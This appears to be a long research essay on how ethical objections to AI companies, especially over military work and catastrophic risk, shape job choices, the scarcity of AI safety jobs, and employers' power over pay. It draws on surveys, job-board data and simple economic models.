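When researchers asked people why the information would not change their decision, about a fifth said that the salary and prestige of a large company outweighed their concern. This answer was especially common among people who worried about privacy. Americans tended to say frankly that high pay attracted them. One wrote that applying depended on how much the company would offer to "buy my morals".

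Canadians more often wrote about needing any job. One wrote that they would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. Unemployment among young Canadians had reached a record 14.5 per cent. Several respondents blamed companies for moving work abroad. The weak job market left them with worse alternatives, much as losing the nonprofit's offer did for Ruth.

Many respondents cited their distance from the harm. People who were uneasy about military work often said their view depended on what their own team did. One said of two companies that "if either directly developed arms I would feel differently". These respondents saw supplying general cloud services as different from developing arms. Others held managers or legislators responsible, or, for harm to mental health, users who they said needed more self-control.

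Students also commonly argued that if they refused, the company would hire someone else, in one case a cheaper foreign worker who would do the job badly. Some thought no employer was free of ethical problems. Several of those concerned about exploitative working conditions said they could not find work if they ruled out every company that had them. One person thought any company would inevitably take part in such practices once it grew large enough, a belief that leaves no moral reason to prefer one large company to another.

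Abdalla and colleagues class many of these replies as moral disengagement, a psychologist's term for the ways people detach their conduct from their own standards. The label suits the respondent who didn't mind mass data collection because he had nothing to hide, but it suits others less well. A graduate with debts and no other offers does have a harder choice than one with three offers, and an engineer who maintains a payroll system is further from a missile strike than one who writes targeting software. A few respondents regarded military work as an honour, so they had nothing to justify.

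The sample limits conclusions about students in general. The researchers recruited through university departments, professors and Reddit forums, and did not pay participants. People who answer unpaid surveys tend to be more socially engaged than average, so the true level of concern may be lower than in the table. About two-thirds of the final-year and graduate group were in Canada. Nearly all attended universities that taught some computing ethics, so there is no comparison group to show whether the teaching had any effect.

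The study is also only indirectly about AI. Its respondents were studying computer science in general, its list of companies left out OpenAI and Anthropic, and catastrophic risk was not among its five issues.

### What worries AI researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 people who had recently written papers on AI or its applications. They report that only 3 per cent prioritise existential risk, the danger that advanced AI causes catastrophic or irreversible harm. The other 97 per cent do not necessarily dismiss that danger, so the figure does not show that objections based on it have little effect on hiring.

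The figure reflects only the answers to an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The researchers sorted the answers into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent, and a separate category for keeping AI under control and in line with human values accounted for 4.0 per cent. Even the most common worry, malicious use, reached only 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and job losses (7.1).

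A person could therefore think AI had a one in ten chance of destroying humanity and still not be counted in the 3 per cent, because she was more worried about something already happening. Answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In an earlier survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019 whether the field should give AI safety more priority, and 68 per cent said yes. Their definition of safety included ordinary reliability, so that figure doesn't measure fear of catastrophe either. The share of AI researchers who would refuse a job because of catastrophic risk could lie almost anywhere between the two numbers, or below both.

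Worrying about AI is also different from objecting to an employer. Nearly a quarter of the answers that O'Donovan and colleagues collected were about what people do with AI after its release, including malicious use, misuse and overuse. A researcher who mainly fears criminal use has little reason to avoid the company that made the model, unless she thinks the company should have prevented it. Worries about the companies themselves were less common. The concentration of power in a few firms accounted for 3.9 per cent of answers, the profit motive for 3.2 per cent and the conduct of large technology companies for 2.1 per cent.

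Yet when O'Donovan and colleagues asked directly, two-thirds of respondents agreed that those who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects on the world. A majority also thought that industry has too much say over research priorities. When asked where governments should change their AI funding, researchers favoured health and education much more than military work. Many people evidently hold these views even though these issues are not their greatest worry.

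The answers date from the summer of 2024, when AI models could do far less than they can now. Only 7.6 per cent of the people invited took part, and 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Among researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work) was inevitable, 5 per cent named existential risk or loss of control, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. Frontier AI companies probably employ an unusually large number of people who hold that view about artificial general intelligence, so their staff may well worry about different things from the average academic.

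### What AI specialists said in 2019 and 2020

Several older surveys included more direct questions about jobs. Most followed the 2018 protests at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to recognise objects in images. Thousands of employees signed a letter against the company's part in it, several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, surveyed recent AI PhD graduates of leading American universities. *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) reports the answers of 254 of them, 11 per cent of those invited. Between 64 and 70 per cent rated each of the following as extremely important in a job: opportunities for growth, good colleagues, technical challenge and control over their own research. About half gave the same rating to salary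 and to having a positive social impact.

Social impact mattered less when the same people described how they had chosen their first job after the doctorate. This may partly reflect a gap between ideals and behaviour, but the two questions also had different formats. People could rate every feature of an ideal job as extremely important, whereas they could name at most five considerations behind their actual choice. Among American citizens, 42 per cent named social impact and 41 per cent named salary. Among those from abroad who had stayed to work in the United States, 61 per cent named salary and 44 per cent named immigration concerns.

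Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the two largest machine-learning conferences, and 17 per cent of those invited took part. They asked what respondents would do if their own organisation took on work they opposed. Opposition varied widely by application. Some 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 per cent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 per cent for military logistics.

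Of those who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75 per cent said they would avoid the project themselves and 42 per cent said they would resign or threaten to. The second group makes up 31 per cent of all respondents, but it combines people who would resign with people who would only threaten to, which is a much less serious step. Zhang and colleagues note that academics were more likely to respond than researchers elsewhere. For many academics, working for an employer that builds weapons would have been a remote possibility.

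*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey for CSET in which industry staff were less hostile to military work. Of the AI professionals who answered, 38 per cent were positive about working on projects funded by the Defense Department, about 40 per cent were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative. A separate CSET summary puts the share who felt extremely negative at 7 per cent. Of those who gave reasons against such work in their own words, 59 per cent mentioned doing harm. The most popular item on a list of possible benefits was the chance to work on interesting problems.

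In an experiment within the survey, each person read about one of five defence contracts that their company might bid for and said how willing they would be to work on it. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather to help American disaster relief, 18 were willing. Of the 19 who read about augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle, only 8 were. A general question about "military work" would not have shown this difference. Because the difference is large and the researchers assigned the contracts at random, the purpose of the work is the most likely explanation, even though the groups were small.

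Resigning, or threatening to, was among the least popular responses to these contracts, whereas 31 per cent of respondents chose it in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. This may be because the CSET survey asked about work such as a headset for soldiers, rather than weapons that select their own targets, and because its respondents had industry jobs to lose. However, only 4 per cent of those invited to the CSET survey replied, and people with strong views on the Pentagon may have been more or less likely to reply.

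A larger survey by RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government, asked about comfort instead of willingness. According to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*, RAND questioned 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. At least a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. Comparing the two surveys, CSET reports that 71 per cent of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, although most accepted a wide range of other military uses. CSET also points out that being uncomfortable with an application is different from refusing to work on it. An engineer may dislike a project and still do it because she likes her colleagues or needs the salary.

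Conditions have changed since these surveys. After a wave of layoffs, Morning Consult's *Tech Workers Take Another Look at Defense in Light of Layoffs* (2023) reported that 34 per cent of technology workers were more likely than a year earlier to apply their skills to military projects, and that 48 per cent supported the use of their work in combat. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2025 Google removed from its principles the promise not to develop AI for weapons, which it had made after Project Maven. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over that project, told Fortune that people working on general-purpose technology did not necessarily expect to end up working for a defence contractor. She also thought that layoffs had left employees with less influence. The scenarios that Zhang and colleagues posed as hypothetical are now closer to ordinary business, and nobody seems to have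 repeated their question on a similar scale.

### Why the answers differ

The same person can give very different answers depending on how a survey question is asked. *AI-Ethics by Design* (2021), a survey of public opinion, had people choose between imperfect systems because respondents can approve of every moral principle when asked about each one separately. Separate ratings therefore tend to make ethics look important.

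Rankings and short lists, by contrast, tend to make ethics look less important, because it has to compete with everything else a person wants. Semafor and G42's *What AI Experts Want From Their Employers* reports that, in a poll of 750 AI professionals in the United States, only 13 per cent put the fit between their own values and the company's purpose among the three features most likely to make them seriously consider an offer, while 38 per cent chose pay and bonuses. But when more junior staff rated the same fit on its own, 50 per cent called it very important.

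G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, paid for the poll, and Semafor's commercial studio produced it without Semafor's journalists. An employer that wants to recruit people like the respondents has an interest in which questions the poll includes and which results the report emphasises. That is a reason to treat the 13 per cent figure with caution, although ethics also ranked last in the independent student survey.

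A consideration can rank low and still affect people's choices. Location also came near the bottom of the G42 poll, at 14 per cent, but AI specialists probably still care where they live. In the CSET survey of doctoral graduates, location was a secondary feature of an ideal job, yet 63 per cent said it had been important in their actual choice. Ethics may work in a similar way. Someone who has already ruled out weapons makers on ethical grounds can truthfully rank ethics below pay when comparing the remaining employers. Average ranks can also hide the people who refuse some jobs outright. If one student in eight puts ethics first and the others put it last, its average rank is still near the bottom.

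Another weakness of hypothetical questions is that people don't have to act on their answers. They can easily tell a researcher they would resign, especially if resigning is what a decent person would do. Thousands signed the letter about Project Maven and only a few resigned, which suggests that signing a letter is much easier than quitting. The comparison is imperfect, because the letter helped to end the contract and so removed the reason for others to leave.

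Applying for a job is actual behaviour, but it too requires little sacrifice. Ruth must have applied to the frontier AI company to get its offer, which she turned down while the nonprofit's offer was open. If Abdalla and colleagues had surveyed her after she applied but before she declined, they would have recorded a conflict between her beliefs and her behaviour. One of their respondents described a similar approach. A company's supply of cloud services to the military would not stop this person from applying, but they would consider it when deciding whether to accept a role.

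Not applying is just as hard to interpret. More than 80 per cent of the final-year students and graduates from Toronto and Waterloo had applied to one of the five large companies, compared with 40 per cent of those from Queen's University, where the companies recruit less actively. Many at Queen's may have thought they had little chance or preferred to live elsewhere, so the lower figure is not clear evidence that they were more principled.

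People also cannot act on objections to things they do not know about. In the CSET survey on defence work, only 17 per cent of those who answered the question said they always knew who was funding their projects. Someone who sincerely opposes military AI may therefore contribute to it for years without knowing.

### Putting a price on an objection

Choice experiments avoid some of these problems. Researchers show people several invented jobs that differ in pay and other features and ask which they prefer. No job is best in every respect, so a respondent who always picks the admirable employer has to give up salary or something else, at least hypothetically. According to *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), which used a similar design to study hiring, such forced choices make it harder for people to give whichever answer sounds best. Choice experiments also let researchers express a moral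 preference as a sum of money.

*Mission of the company, prosocial attitudes and job preferences* (Non, Rohde and colleagues, 2019), the closest example to AI work, surveyed 1,498 master's students in science and engineering at the Dutch universities of Delft and Eindhoven. Each student ranked three jobs at high-tech companies, and did this five times with different jobs. Some companies pursued only profit, while others also pursued innovation or social responsibility and sustainability. The jobs also varied in autonomy, teamwork, workload, job security and pay.

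On average, the students would give up about €200 a month after tax to work for the socially responsible company instead of the one that pursued only profit. That was roughly a tenth of typical starting salaries, which were €1,800 to €2,200. They would give up about €150 a month for a company devoted to innovation and about €400 for full control over their own work. Women, more altruistic students and less competitive ones valued a social mission more. Students with better grades were no less attracted to it. The students generally preferred a profit-making company with a social mission to a nonprofit.

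Non and colleagues warn against reading the €200 as a forecast of actual pay differences. Students varied widely in how much they valued a company's mission, and those who valued it most would tend to take the mission-driven jobs, which would make the difference in pay smaller. Real applicants may also distrust a company's claims about its mission. Most importantly, the jobs were hypothetical, so students gave up no money by choosing the more admirable one. In defence of the method, Non and colleagues cite research on immigration in which choices in a forced-choice experiment closely matched real referendum votes.

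Even taken at face value, the Dutch result concerns the attraction of a good employer, not the objection to a harmful one, since the least admirable company on offer only aimed to make money. Attraction and objection can differ, as they did in the Zurich laboratory, so the Dutch figure doesn't show what a student would demand to work on surveillance, let alone on something she thought might end in catastrophe.

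No published experiment appears to have measured, with real pay at stake, how much AI or software workers would give up to avoid an employer they object to. The CSET experiment randomised the purpose of the work but not the salary. An experiment that varied both could show how many qualified people would accept a job at each salary, and how many would refuse at any salary. This would be more useful than another average, because the premium a company must pay depends on the last person it needs to hire. Describing one employer that sells to an army and another that trains frontier models could also separate objections that the surveys tend to combine.

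The hard part would be making the choices real. The Brazilian job-platform experiment did this only to a modest extent, by rewarding participants with genuine job advertisements. For engineers on six-figure salaries, researchers could instead study offers that companies have already made. Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025) used such offers to find out how much American technology workers value working from home, according to UCLA Anderson Review. They sorted job offers, worth about $239,000 a year on average, into 4,352 groups. The offers in each group shared a company, job title, experience level and city, but at least one was for a remote job and at least one was not.

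The same method is harder to apply to ethics, because one company can offer both remote and office jobs, but its moral reputation usually covers everyone who works there. Comparing offers from different companies would make it hard to separate the effect of ethics from their other differences. A cleaner test would need two similar teams within one company, with only one working on a weapons contract, and a record of who turned down each job and at what salary.

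## How few acceptable jobs there are

How much a moral objection narrows someone's choice of jobs depends on what they object to and what else they need from a job. CSET counted about 1.6 million American advertisements for AI development jobs between January 2010 and February 2026, or roughly 100,000 a year. An engineer who refuses only to build weapons could apply for most of them. Someone who wants a safety role, but not at a large AI company, has far fewer options. The 80,000 Hours job board has listed about a thousand such posts a year, in several countries and requiring many different skills.

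### Ruling out a company, a team or a task

Some people rule out a whole company, usually because they think any job there helps it do harm. Others rule out only certain teams, as most of the concerned students did in the survey by Abdalla and colleagues. An engineer might also join a team but decline certain tasks, such as maintaining a company's servers but refusing to help with one defence customer.

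A narrow objection leaves more jobs open but is harder to act on. An applicant who objects to a whole company can choose not to apply there. An applicant who objects only to certain customers may not learn from the advert whether a team serves them, and her manager can give the team new work after she joins. Someone who objects only to certain tasks depends on her manager to let her refuse them.

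Objections can also extend to an employer's partners. MATS, a fellowship that trains people to do AI safety research, pairs each participant with an experienced mentor. The mentors listed on its *Summer 2026* page include people from Anthropic's Alignment Science team, Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute. Someone who objects to Anthropic could apply only to the other mentors, or decide that the whole programme is too close to the company.

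### What an applicant can find out beforehand

A company's safety framework describes which dangerous capabilities it promises to test for and what it promises to do if a model has them, but these promises are a poor guide to what the company will do in three years. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to agreed danger limits. The same four companies once banned military uses of their models, but reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. An engineer who chose one of these companies in 2023 for its ban on military work would have seen the ban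 reversed within three years.

The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence collected up to June 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas. The grades for three of those areas appear here beside the overall grade.

| Company | Overall | Existential safety | Current harms | Governance and accountability |
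|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | B− | B |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C | C− |
| Meta | D+ | F | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | C− | D− |
| xAI | F | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The grade for the issue that concerns an applicant is more useful to her than the overall grade. Someone worried about catastrophe would look at existential safety, where the top three companies score almost the same and no company gets above a D+. If she required a B, no company on the list would be acceptable. Someone worried about harm to users would look at current harms, where two Chinese companies score higher than Meta.

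The grades could badly mislead a pacifist. Military use is only one of nine indicators under current harms, where Anthropic has the best grade even though reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements". An applicant with this objection would do better to ignore the grades and read the evidence on military use that the institute publishes with them. The index has no indicator for how companies treat the contractors who label their data.

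The index also relies mainly on public information, so a low grade may mean a company is secretive rather than careless. The Future of Life Institute cannot check companies' claims about themselves, and four of the nine companies did not return its questionnaire. It acknowledges that its method may undervalue qualities that are hard to measure, such as safety culture. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe, so a company's grade partly depends on whether it shares that policy view.

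Other ratings include a ranking of safety frameworks by the nonprofit SaferAI and those on the website AI Lab Watch, which was last updated in September 2025. They are not fully independent confirmation, because the institute's index draws on both.

Former staff can describe the culture that ratings miss. Benton and Coxon, for example, explained publicly why they left Anthropic. But people who leave in protest are not typical of everyone who leaves, and some former employees cannot speak freely. The institute reports that Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company. An applicant who hears few complaints from former Meta staff therefore can't conclude that they had none. She may learn more by asking in private what happened the last time someone refused a project.

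### The number of safety jobs and applicants

About 1,100 people worked full-time in AI safety in 2025, according to a rough count based on organisations' websites. Around 600 did technical work and 500 did non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. A similar estimate for 2022 was 400. The 2025 count probably misses many people, since it covers few researchers whose employers do not describe their work as AI safety and leaves out several Chinese groups. It also includes some people who work mostly on other questions in AI ethics. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which reviewed the evidence in April 2026, found no reliable figure for 2026.

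Even if the true number is twice as high, the field is small and very fragmented. About three-quarters of the technical organisations in the count had ten or fewer staff. A group of five people may not hire anyone for a year or more, so few jobs are open at any one time.

The best record of openings is the 80,000 Hours job board, which listed 3,654 positions in AI safety and security at 540 organisations between March 2023 and March 2026, or about 1,200 a year. Six AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek) posted 645 of these, including 253 at Anthropic. Another 440 came from 53 nonprofits, 229 from universities, and 386 from public institutions, including 215 from Britain's AI Security Institute. More than half fit none of these groups, and many of those came from small companies that are difficult to classify.

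Research was the most common skill, needed in 43 per cent of postings, followed by policy (24 per cent) and software engineering (21 per cent). Employers need very different mixes of skills, so the same objection restricts some people much more than others. The table shows how many postings a person would lose by refusing to work for any of the six companies. Some postings appear in more than one row because they needed several skills.

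| Main skill | All postings | At the six AI companies | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | 683 | 314 | 46% |
| Software engineering | 758 | 253 | 33% |
| Research | 1,571 | 239 | 15% |
| Policy | 890 | 90 | 10% |
| Operations | 702 | 42 | 6% |

A policy specialist who objects to every frontier AI company gives up about a tenth of the openings in her field, while a security specialist with the same objection gives up nearly half. Among postings that required both security and software skills, the share was 56 per cent.

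These figures have several weaknesses. 80,000 Hours lists only jobs it considers especially useful, so the figures already reflect its ethical judgement, and many readers would judge differently which jobs are acceptable. Organisations fill some posts, particularly senior ones, without advertising them. One advert may lead to several hires or to none, and an employer that fails to fill a post may advertise it again. The board also doesn't record how many people applied.

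Training programmes provide better figures on applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. After two rounds of screening, 804 remained for the mentors to consider, and 126 (5.7 per cent of all applicants) received offers. In summer 2022, MATS accepted a third of its applicants. Policy was more competitive than technical work in 2026, with 17 offers for the 445 people who chose that track. The MATS website says that 75 per cent of earlier participants now work in the field, which suggests that getting into the programme is harder than finding a job afterwards. MATS is unusually prestigious, though, and graduates of lesser-known programmes may do worse.

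Many other fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. These rates make entry look harder than it is, because someone who applies to ten programmes and gets into one adds nine rejections to the statistics. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete fellowships in 2026. That is about twice the entire workforce counted in 2025, and well above the average number of jobs the board lists in a year. Some will be on their second fellowship and others will return to their studies, but there are clearly not enough junior jobs for the rest.

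### Why posts stay empty when hundreds apply

One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a single post on special projects. Yet employers in the field say they cannot find the people they need, and some posts stay open for months. MATS concludes from 23 interviews in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders that the main shortage is of senior people who can supervise others. An organisation with too few of them cannot train beginners, so it hires only people who can work with little help.

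Suppose a nonprofit has four senior researchers, each of whom can supervise three juniors. It already employs 12 juniors, so it can't take on another, however talented or cheap. It has money for a fifth senior researcher and advertises the post. Three hundred people apply, but nearly all are juniors, so the post stays empty. Without a fifth supervisor, the nonprofit can't hire three more juniors either. The juniors who miss out don't gain the experience that would make them senior, so the shortage can last for years.

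The lack of supervisors also affects how organisations hire. A bad hire takes up time that a senior researcher cannot spare, so managers look for strong evidence that a candidate can work independently. Interviewees told MATS that the most persuasive evidence was having worked with the candidate themselves, or a recommendation from someone whose judgment they trusted. They gave little weight to a professor's letter, because professors praise all their students highly. Fellowships help because a mentor watches each participant for months, but this makes getting hired even harder for people who can't get into one.

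AI may be making acceptable jobs even scarcer. Interviewees said that experienced engineers gained more from AI coding tools than beginners, who often accepted badly designed code. They expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. If they are right, there could be fewer junior jobs even if the field receives more money.

80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* identifies a particular shortage of research managers, who support and organise other people's research. They do not need to be outstanding researchers, and former project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. But most people who enter the field want to do research themselves, so few apply. The article also calls for executives who have managed teams of 30 or more. It is based largely on a conversation with MATS's co-executive director, so it adds little independent support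 to the MATS interviews.

Operations staff handle work such as contracts, payroll and recruitment, and an organisation without a head of operations can find itself unable to hire anyone else. A nonprofit can hire an accountant from any industry, but it usually wants the head of a training programme to know the field already. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a market where most candidates are either committed but junior, or experienced managers with little interest in AI risk.

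Many policy jobs are in Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. MATS found that technically strong candidates often didn't understand how government works, which they could learn only by working in it. MATS did fewer interviews about policy than about technical work, so this finding is less certain.

Some job seekers doubt that operations staff and other non-researchers are scarce. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes spending six months on courses, networking and unpaid projects for two AI safety organisations. Career advisers had assured Marais, a web designer, that the field needed her skills. By the end, she had some promising leads but no paid contract. A reader who works in communications replied that if demand were really so high, nobody would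 need to do months of unpaid work to get a job, and suggested talking about a shortage of "highly skilled generalists" instead.

Employers may also add to the shortage by being too cautious. One experienced professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. A hiring manager at another organisation said that each round produced at least 20 candidates who looked ready to advance. If that is common, many posts stay empty because employers are waiting for a perfect candidate. Interviews with hiring managers, such as those by MATS, are unlikely to reveal this, since a manager who rejects good people will probably believe that good people are rare. The shortage of supervisors still convincingly explains the scarcity of junior research jobs, because training a beginner takes up a senior researcher's time, but it explains much less about a vacancy for an experienced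 recruiter or web designer.

### How 200 openings become three

Suppose Daniel, an engineer, finds 200 openings. His skills match 50 of them, and 20 of those are in places where he can live. Ten of those 20 are at his level of seniority. If he objects to the employers offering 70 per cent of the remaining jobs, he has three left.

If Daniel has a 5 per cent chance of an offer from each job, he has a 95 per cent chance of rejection. His chance of getting at least one offer from *n* jobs is

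1 − 0.95^*n*

The chance is about 40 per cent with ten jobs and about 14 per cent with three. Daniel could make up the difference by searching for longer. If three new acceptable jobs appear every three months, he will need about ten months to apply for ten of them. Without his objections, he could have applied for ten in the first three months.

The 30 per cent figure is an illustration, and a fairly severe one. A security specialist who refuses to work for any of the six large AI companies still has 54 per cent of the postings on the 80,000 Hours board. To reach 30 per cent, she would also need to rule out other employers, perhaps including firms that sell to armed forces and nonprofits that work closely with those companies.

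The formula also assumes that employers decide independently, so that a rejection from one does not make a rejection from the next more likely. In practice, the same weakness in an application can put off every employer. MATS (2026) found that a reference from an AI safety organisation was more strongly associated with selection for its fellowship than any other type of reference. An applicant without one is likely to be at a disadvantage almost everywhere. Funding also connects employers' decisions. Probably more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, so a change in its plans could close several vacancies at once.

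Suppose one in five applicants like Daniel has a strong reference and a 21 per cent chance at each job, while the others have a 1 per cent chance. The average chance is still 5 per cent.

| Assumption | Chance of an offer from ten jobs | Chance from three jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision is independent | 40% | 14% |
| One applicant in five has a strong reference | 26% | 13% |
| All employers make the same decision | 5% | 5% |

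Correlated rejections lower the chance of an offer, especially for people who apply to many jobs. They also mean that applicants lose less by ruling out employers on ethical grounds. In the extreme case where all employers make the same decision, Daniel loses nothing by ruling out seven of them, because they would have given him the same answer as the other three. In the middle case, his objections lower his chance of an offer from 91 per cent to 51 per cent if he has the reference, so he can still expect a reasonable search to succeed. Without the reference, his chance falls from 10 per cent to 3 per cent, and he may have to choose between his objections and working in the field.

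Employers can agree about an applicant and still be wrong. In three MATS cohorts, scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but had essentially no relationship with mentors' later ratings of those people. This may be partly because mentors rated only those who got in, most of whom had probably done well on the test. But if many employers rely on the same uninformative test, an able applicant who does badly on it will be rejected repeatedly and may wrongly conclude that they are unsuited to the work.

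### The market for AI ethics staff

People who object mainly to the harm AI products do today may look for work in corporate AI ethics, where staff advise companies on problems such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy. Forecasters once expected this profession to grow quickly. The Star's *AI ethicists were supposed to be a booming job category* describes Lisa Talia Moretti, who advised companies in Britain on how to adopt AI humanely until she found that jobs in her field had "fallen off a cliff". The Hustle's *There’s no time for ethics in the AI arms race*, summarising a report in the business magazine Inc., contrasts ethicists who cannot find work with other AI specialists, some of whom receive huge pay packages.

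Donig, a research fellow at All Tech Is Human, has tracked jobs in what the organisation calls responsible technology. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig reports that ethics positions, such as AI ethicists and algorithm auditors, fell from 58 per cent of these jobs in 2021 to 8 per cent in 2025. Technical jobs that put legal and regulatory requirements into practice rose to 66 per cent. The remaining ethics positions were increasingly temporary contracts with little power over products.

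The number of ethics jobs seems to have fallen along with their share, although the share could also have fallen because other kinds of job grew faster. For the number of ethics jobs to stay the same, the total number of jobs would have had to grow about sevenfold, which is a lot for four years. Moretti's experience also suggests that the number fell.

Even when a company advertises an ethics job, an applicant may not consider it worth taking. Donig, in *The State of Responsible, Ethical, and Public Interest Tech Jobs*, examined 847 postings for jobs in AI ethics, responsible AI and AI safety. Some were compliance jobs, and others were technical jobs that involved testing models for bias or building safeguards. In a third group, which Donig says insiders call "ethics theater", staff may write guidelines that engineers can ignore. Warning signs include reporting to the marketing department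 and having no budget. Better signs are a place in the product development process and examples of products that the company changed for ethical reasons. Donig does not say how many postings were in each group, so the article is more useful for judging a particular advert than for estimating how many good jobs exist.

Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*, which summarises an article in The Economist, reports that AI companies increasingly look for people trained in philosophy. Part of its evidence is that 5.1 per cent of American philosophy graduates were unemployed, compared with 7 per cent of computer science graduates. Those figures cover every kind of job, so they don't show that AI companies hired the philosophers. Even if AI companies are hiring more philosophers, that doesn't increase the number of acceptable employers for someone who objects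 to those companies.

Corporate ethics jobs and safety jobs are scarce for different reasons. Safety organisations often have money for jobs they can't fill, while companies seem to no longer want many of the ethics jobs they once created. More training would therefore help some people who want safety jobs, particularly if it produced supervisors, but it would do little for ethicists whom companies no longer want to hire. New regulations could create demand, but mostly for compliance staff.

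### New organisations, funders and founders

New employers could give people with objections more choice. Between 2010 and 2025 the number of technical AI safety organisations grew by about 24 per cent a year, doubling roughly every three years, and staff numbers grew by about 21 per cent a year. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* includes a guess that at most a few dozen new organisations now start each year and that some soon close.

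*AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) argues that the field could grow faster if it gave more status to people who start organisations. It says that researchers and prolific writers get most of the admiration, which drives potential founders elsewhere. The essay acknowledges a conflict of interest, since its writer had founded an AI safety organisation. One commenter agreed that more people should start organisations but found the arguments weak, and added that the best-known founders in AI safety are arguably those who started OpenAI, Anthropic and perhaps DeepMind. People who object to those companies would think the most successful new organisations have made the problem worse.

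Nobody has good evidence on whether founders are scarce. The review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found only anecdotes, and suggested that there may be enough potential founders but too little support for them. MATS increased support in 2026 by adding a track for founders and people who build up the field, and by starting to run three fellowships a year.

New organisations also need funders. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide which AI safety projects receive grants, and they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some say they leave good opportunities unfunded because they lack time to assess them. Two of the main funders are expanding fast. In one year, Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten and Coefficient Giving tripled its technical AI safety team. Additional independent funders would also help, because Coefficient Giving does not support certain kinds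 of project, and organisations that do such work may struggle to find money elsewhere.

Much of the new money may come from Anthropic shareholders, if the company lists on the stock market. Their donations could pay for many jobs outside the frontier AI companies. But someone who thinks Anthropic is making the world more dangerous might hesitate to take a salary that depends on its share price, or wonder how freely a nonprofit with such donors could criticise the company.

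Money and founders do not remove the shortage of supervisors. If two senior researchers leave a nonprofit to start their own, there is one more employer but no more capacity to train juniors. The new organisation helps someone who objected to the old one, but does little for the hundreds of beginners looking for a first job. The number of beginners is also rising faster than the number of employers. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the summer 2026 programme received 2,210 completed applications, 70 per cent more than the previous cohort.

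## How a lack of alternatives affects pay, bargaining and the freedom to leave

An employer can pay less when its staff wouldn't willingly work anywhere else, even if many companies nearby want to hire them. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, trace this power, known as monopsony, to the size of some employers, workers' ignorance of other jobs, and differences in what workers want from a job. A moral objection to rival employers is one such difference.

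### How an employer gains power over pay

Suppose two AI companies offer identical jobs at identical pay. If workers don't care which one they work for, a company that cuts pay slightly loses all its staff to the other. But if half its staff think the other company is reckless, those people stay and the cut saves money. The economist Alan Manning opened a 2003 book with a similar thought experiment, a pay cut of one cent, to show what the standard model of competition assumes. In *Monopsony in labor markets* (2021), he reviewed the growing evidence and concluded that employers have considerable monopsony power.

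Economists measure this power by how strongly the supply of workers to one company responds to that company's pay. Call the response *e*. If *e* is 2, a 10 per cent pay cut loses the company 20 per cent of its staff. A company that maximises profit and pays everyone in a job the same amount then sets

pay = contribution × *e*/(1 + *e*)

where the contribution is what the last worker hired adds to revenue.

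The formula follows from the cost of hiring one more person. Suppose a company employs ten researchers at $300,000 each and *e* is 2. To attract an eleventh, it has to raise pay by 5 per cent, to $315,000. It must give the other ten the same rise, so the eleventh costs $315,000 plus ten rises of $15,000, or $465,000. The company hires her only if she contributes at least $465,000, but it pays her 68 per cent of that amount. In general, an extra worker costs *w*(1 + 1/*e*), where *w* is the wage, and the company stops hiring when this cost equals the worker's contribution.

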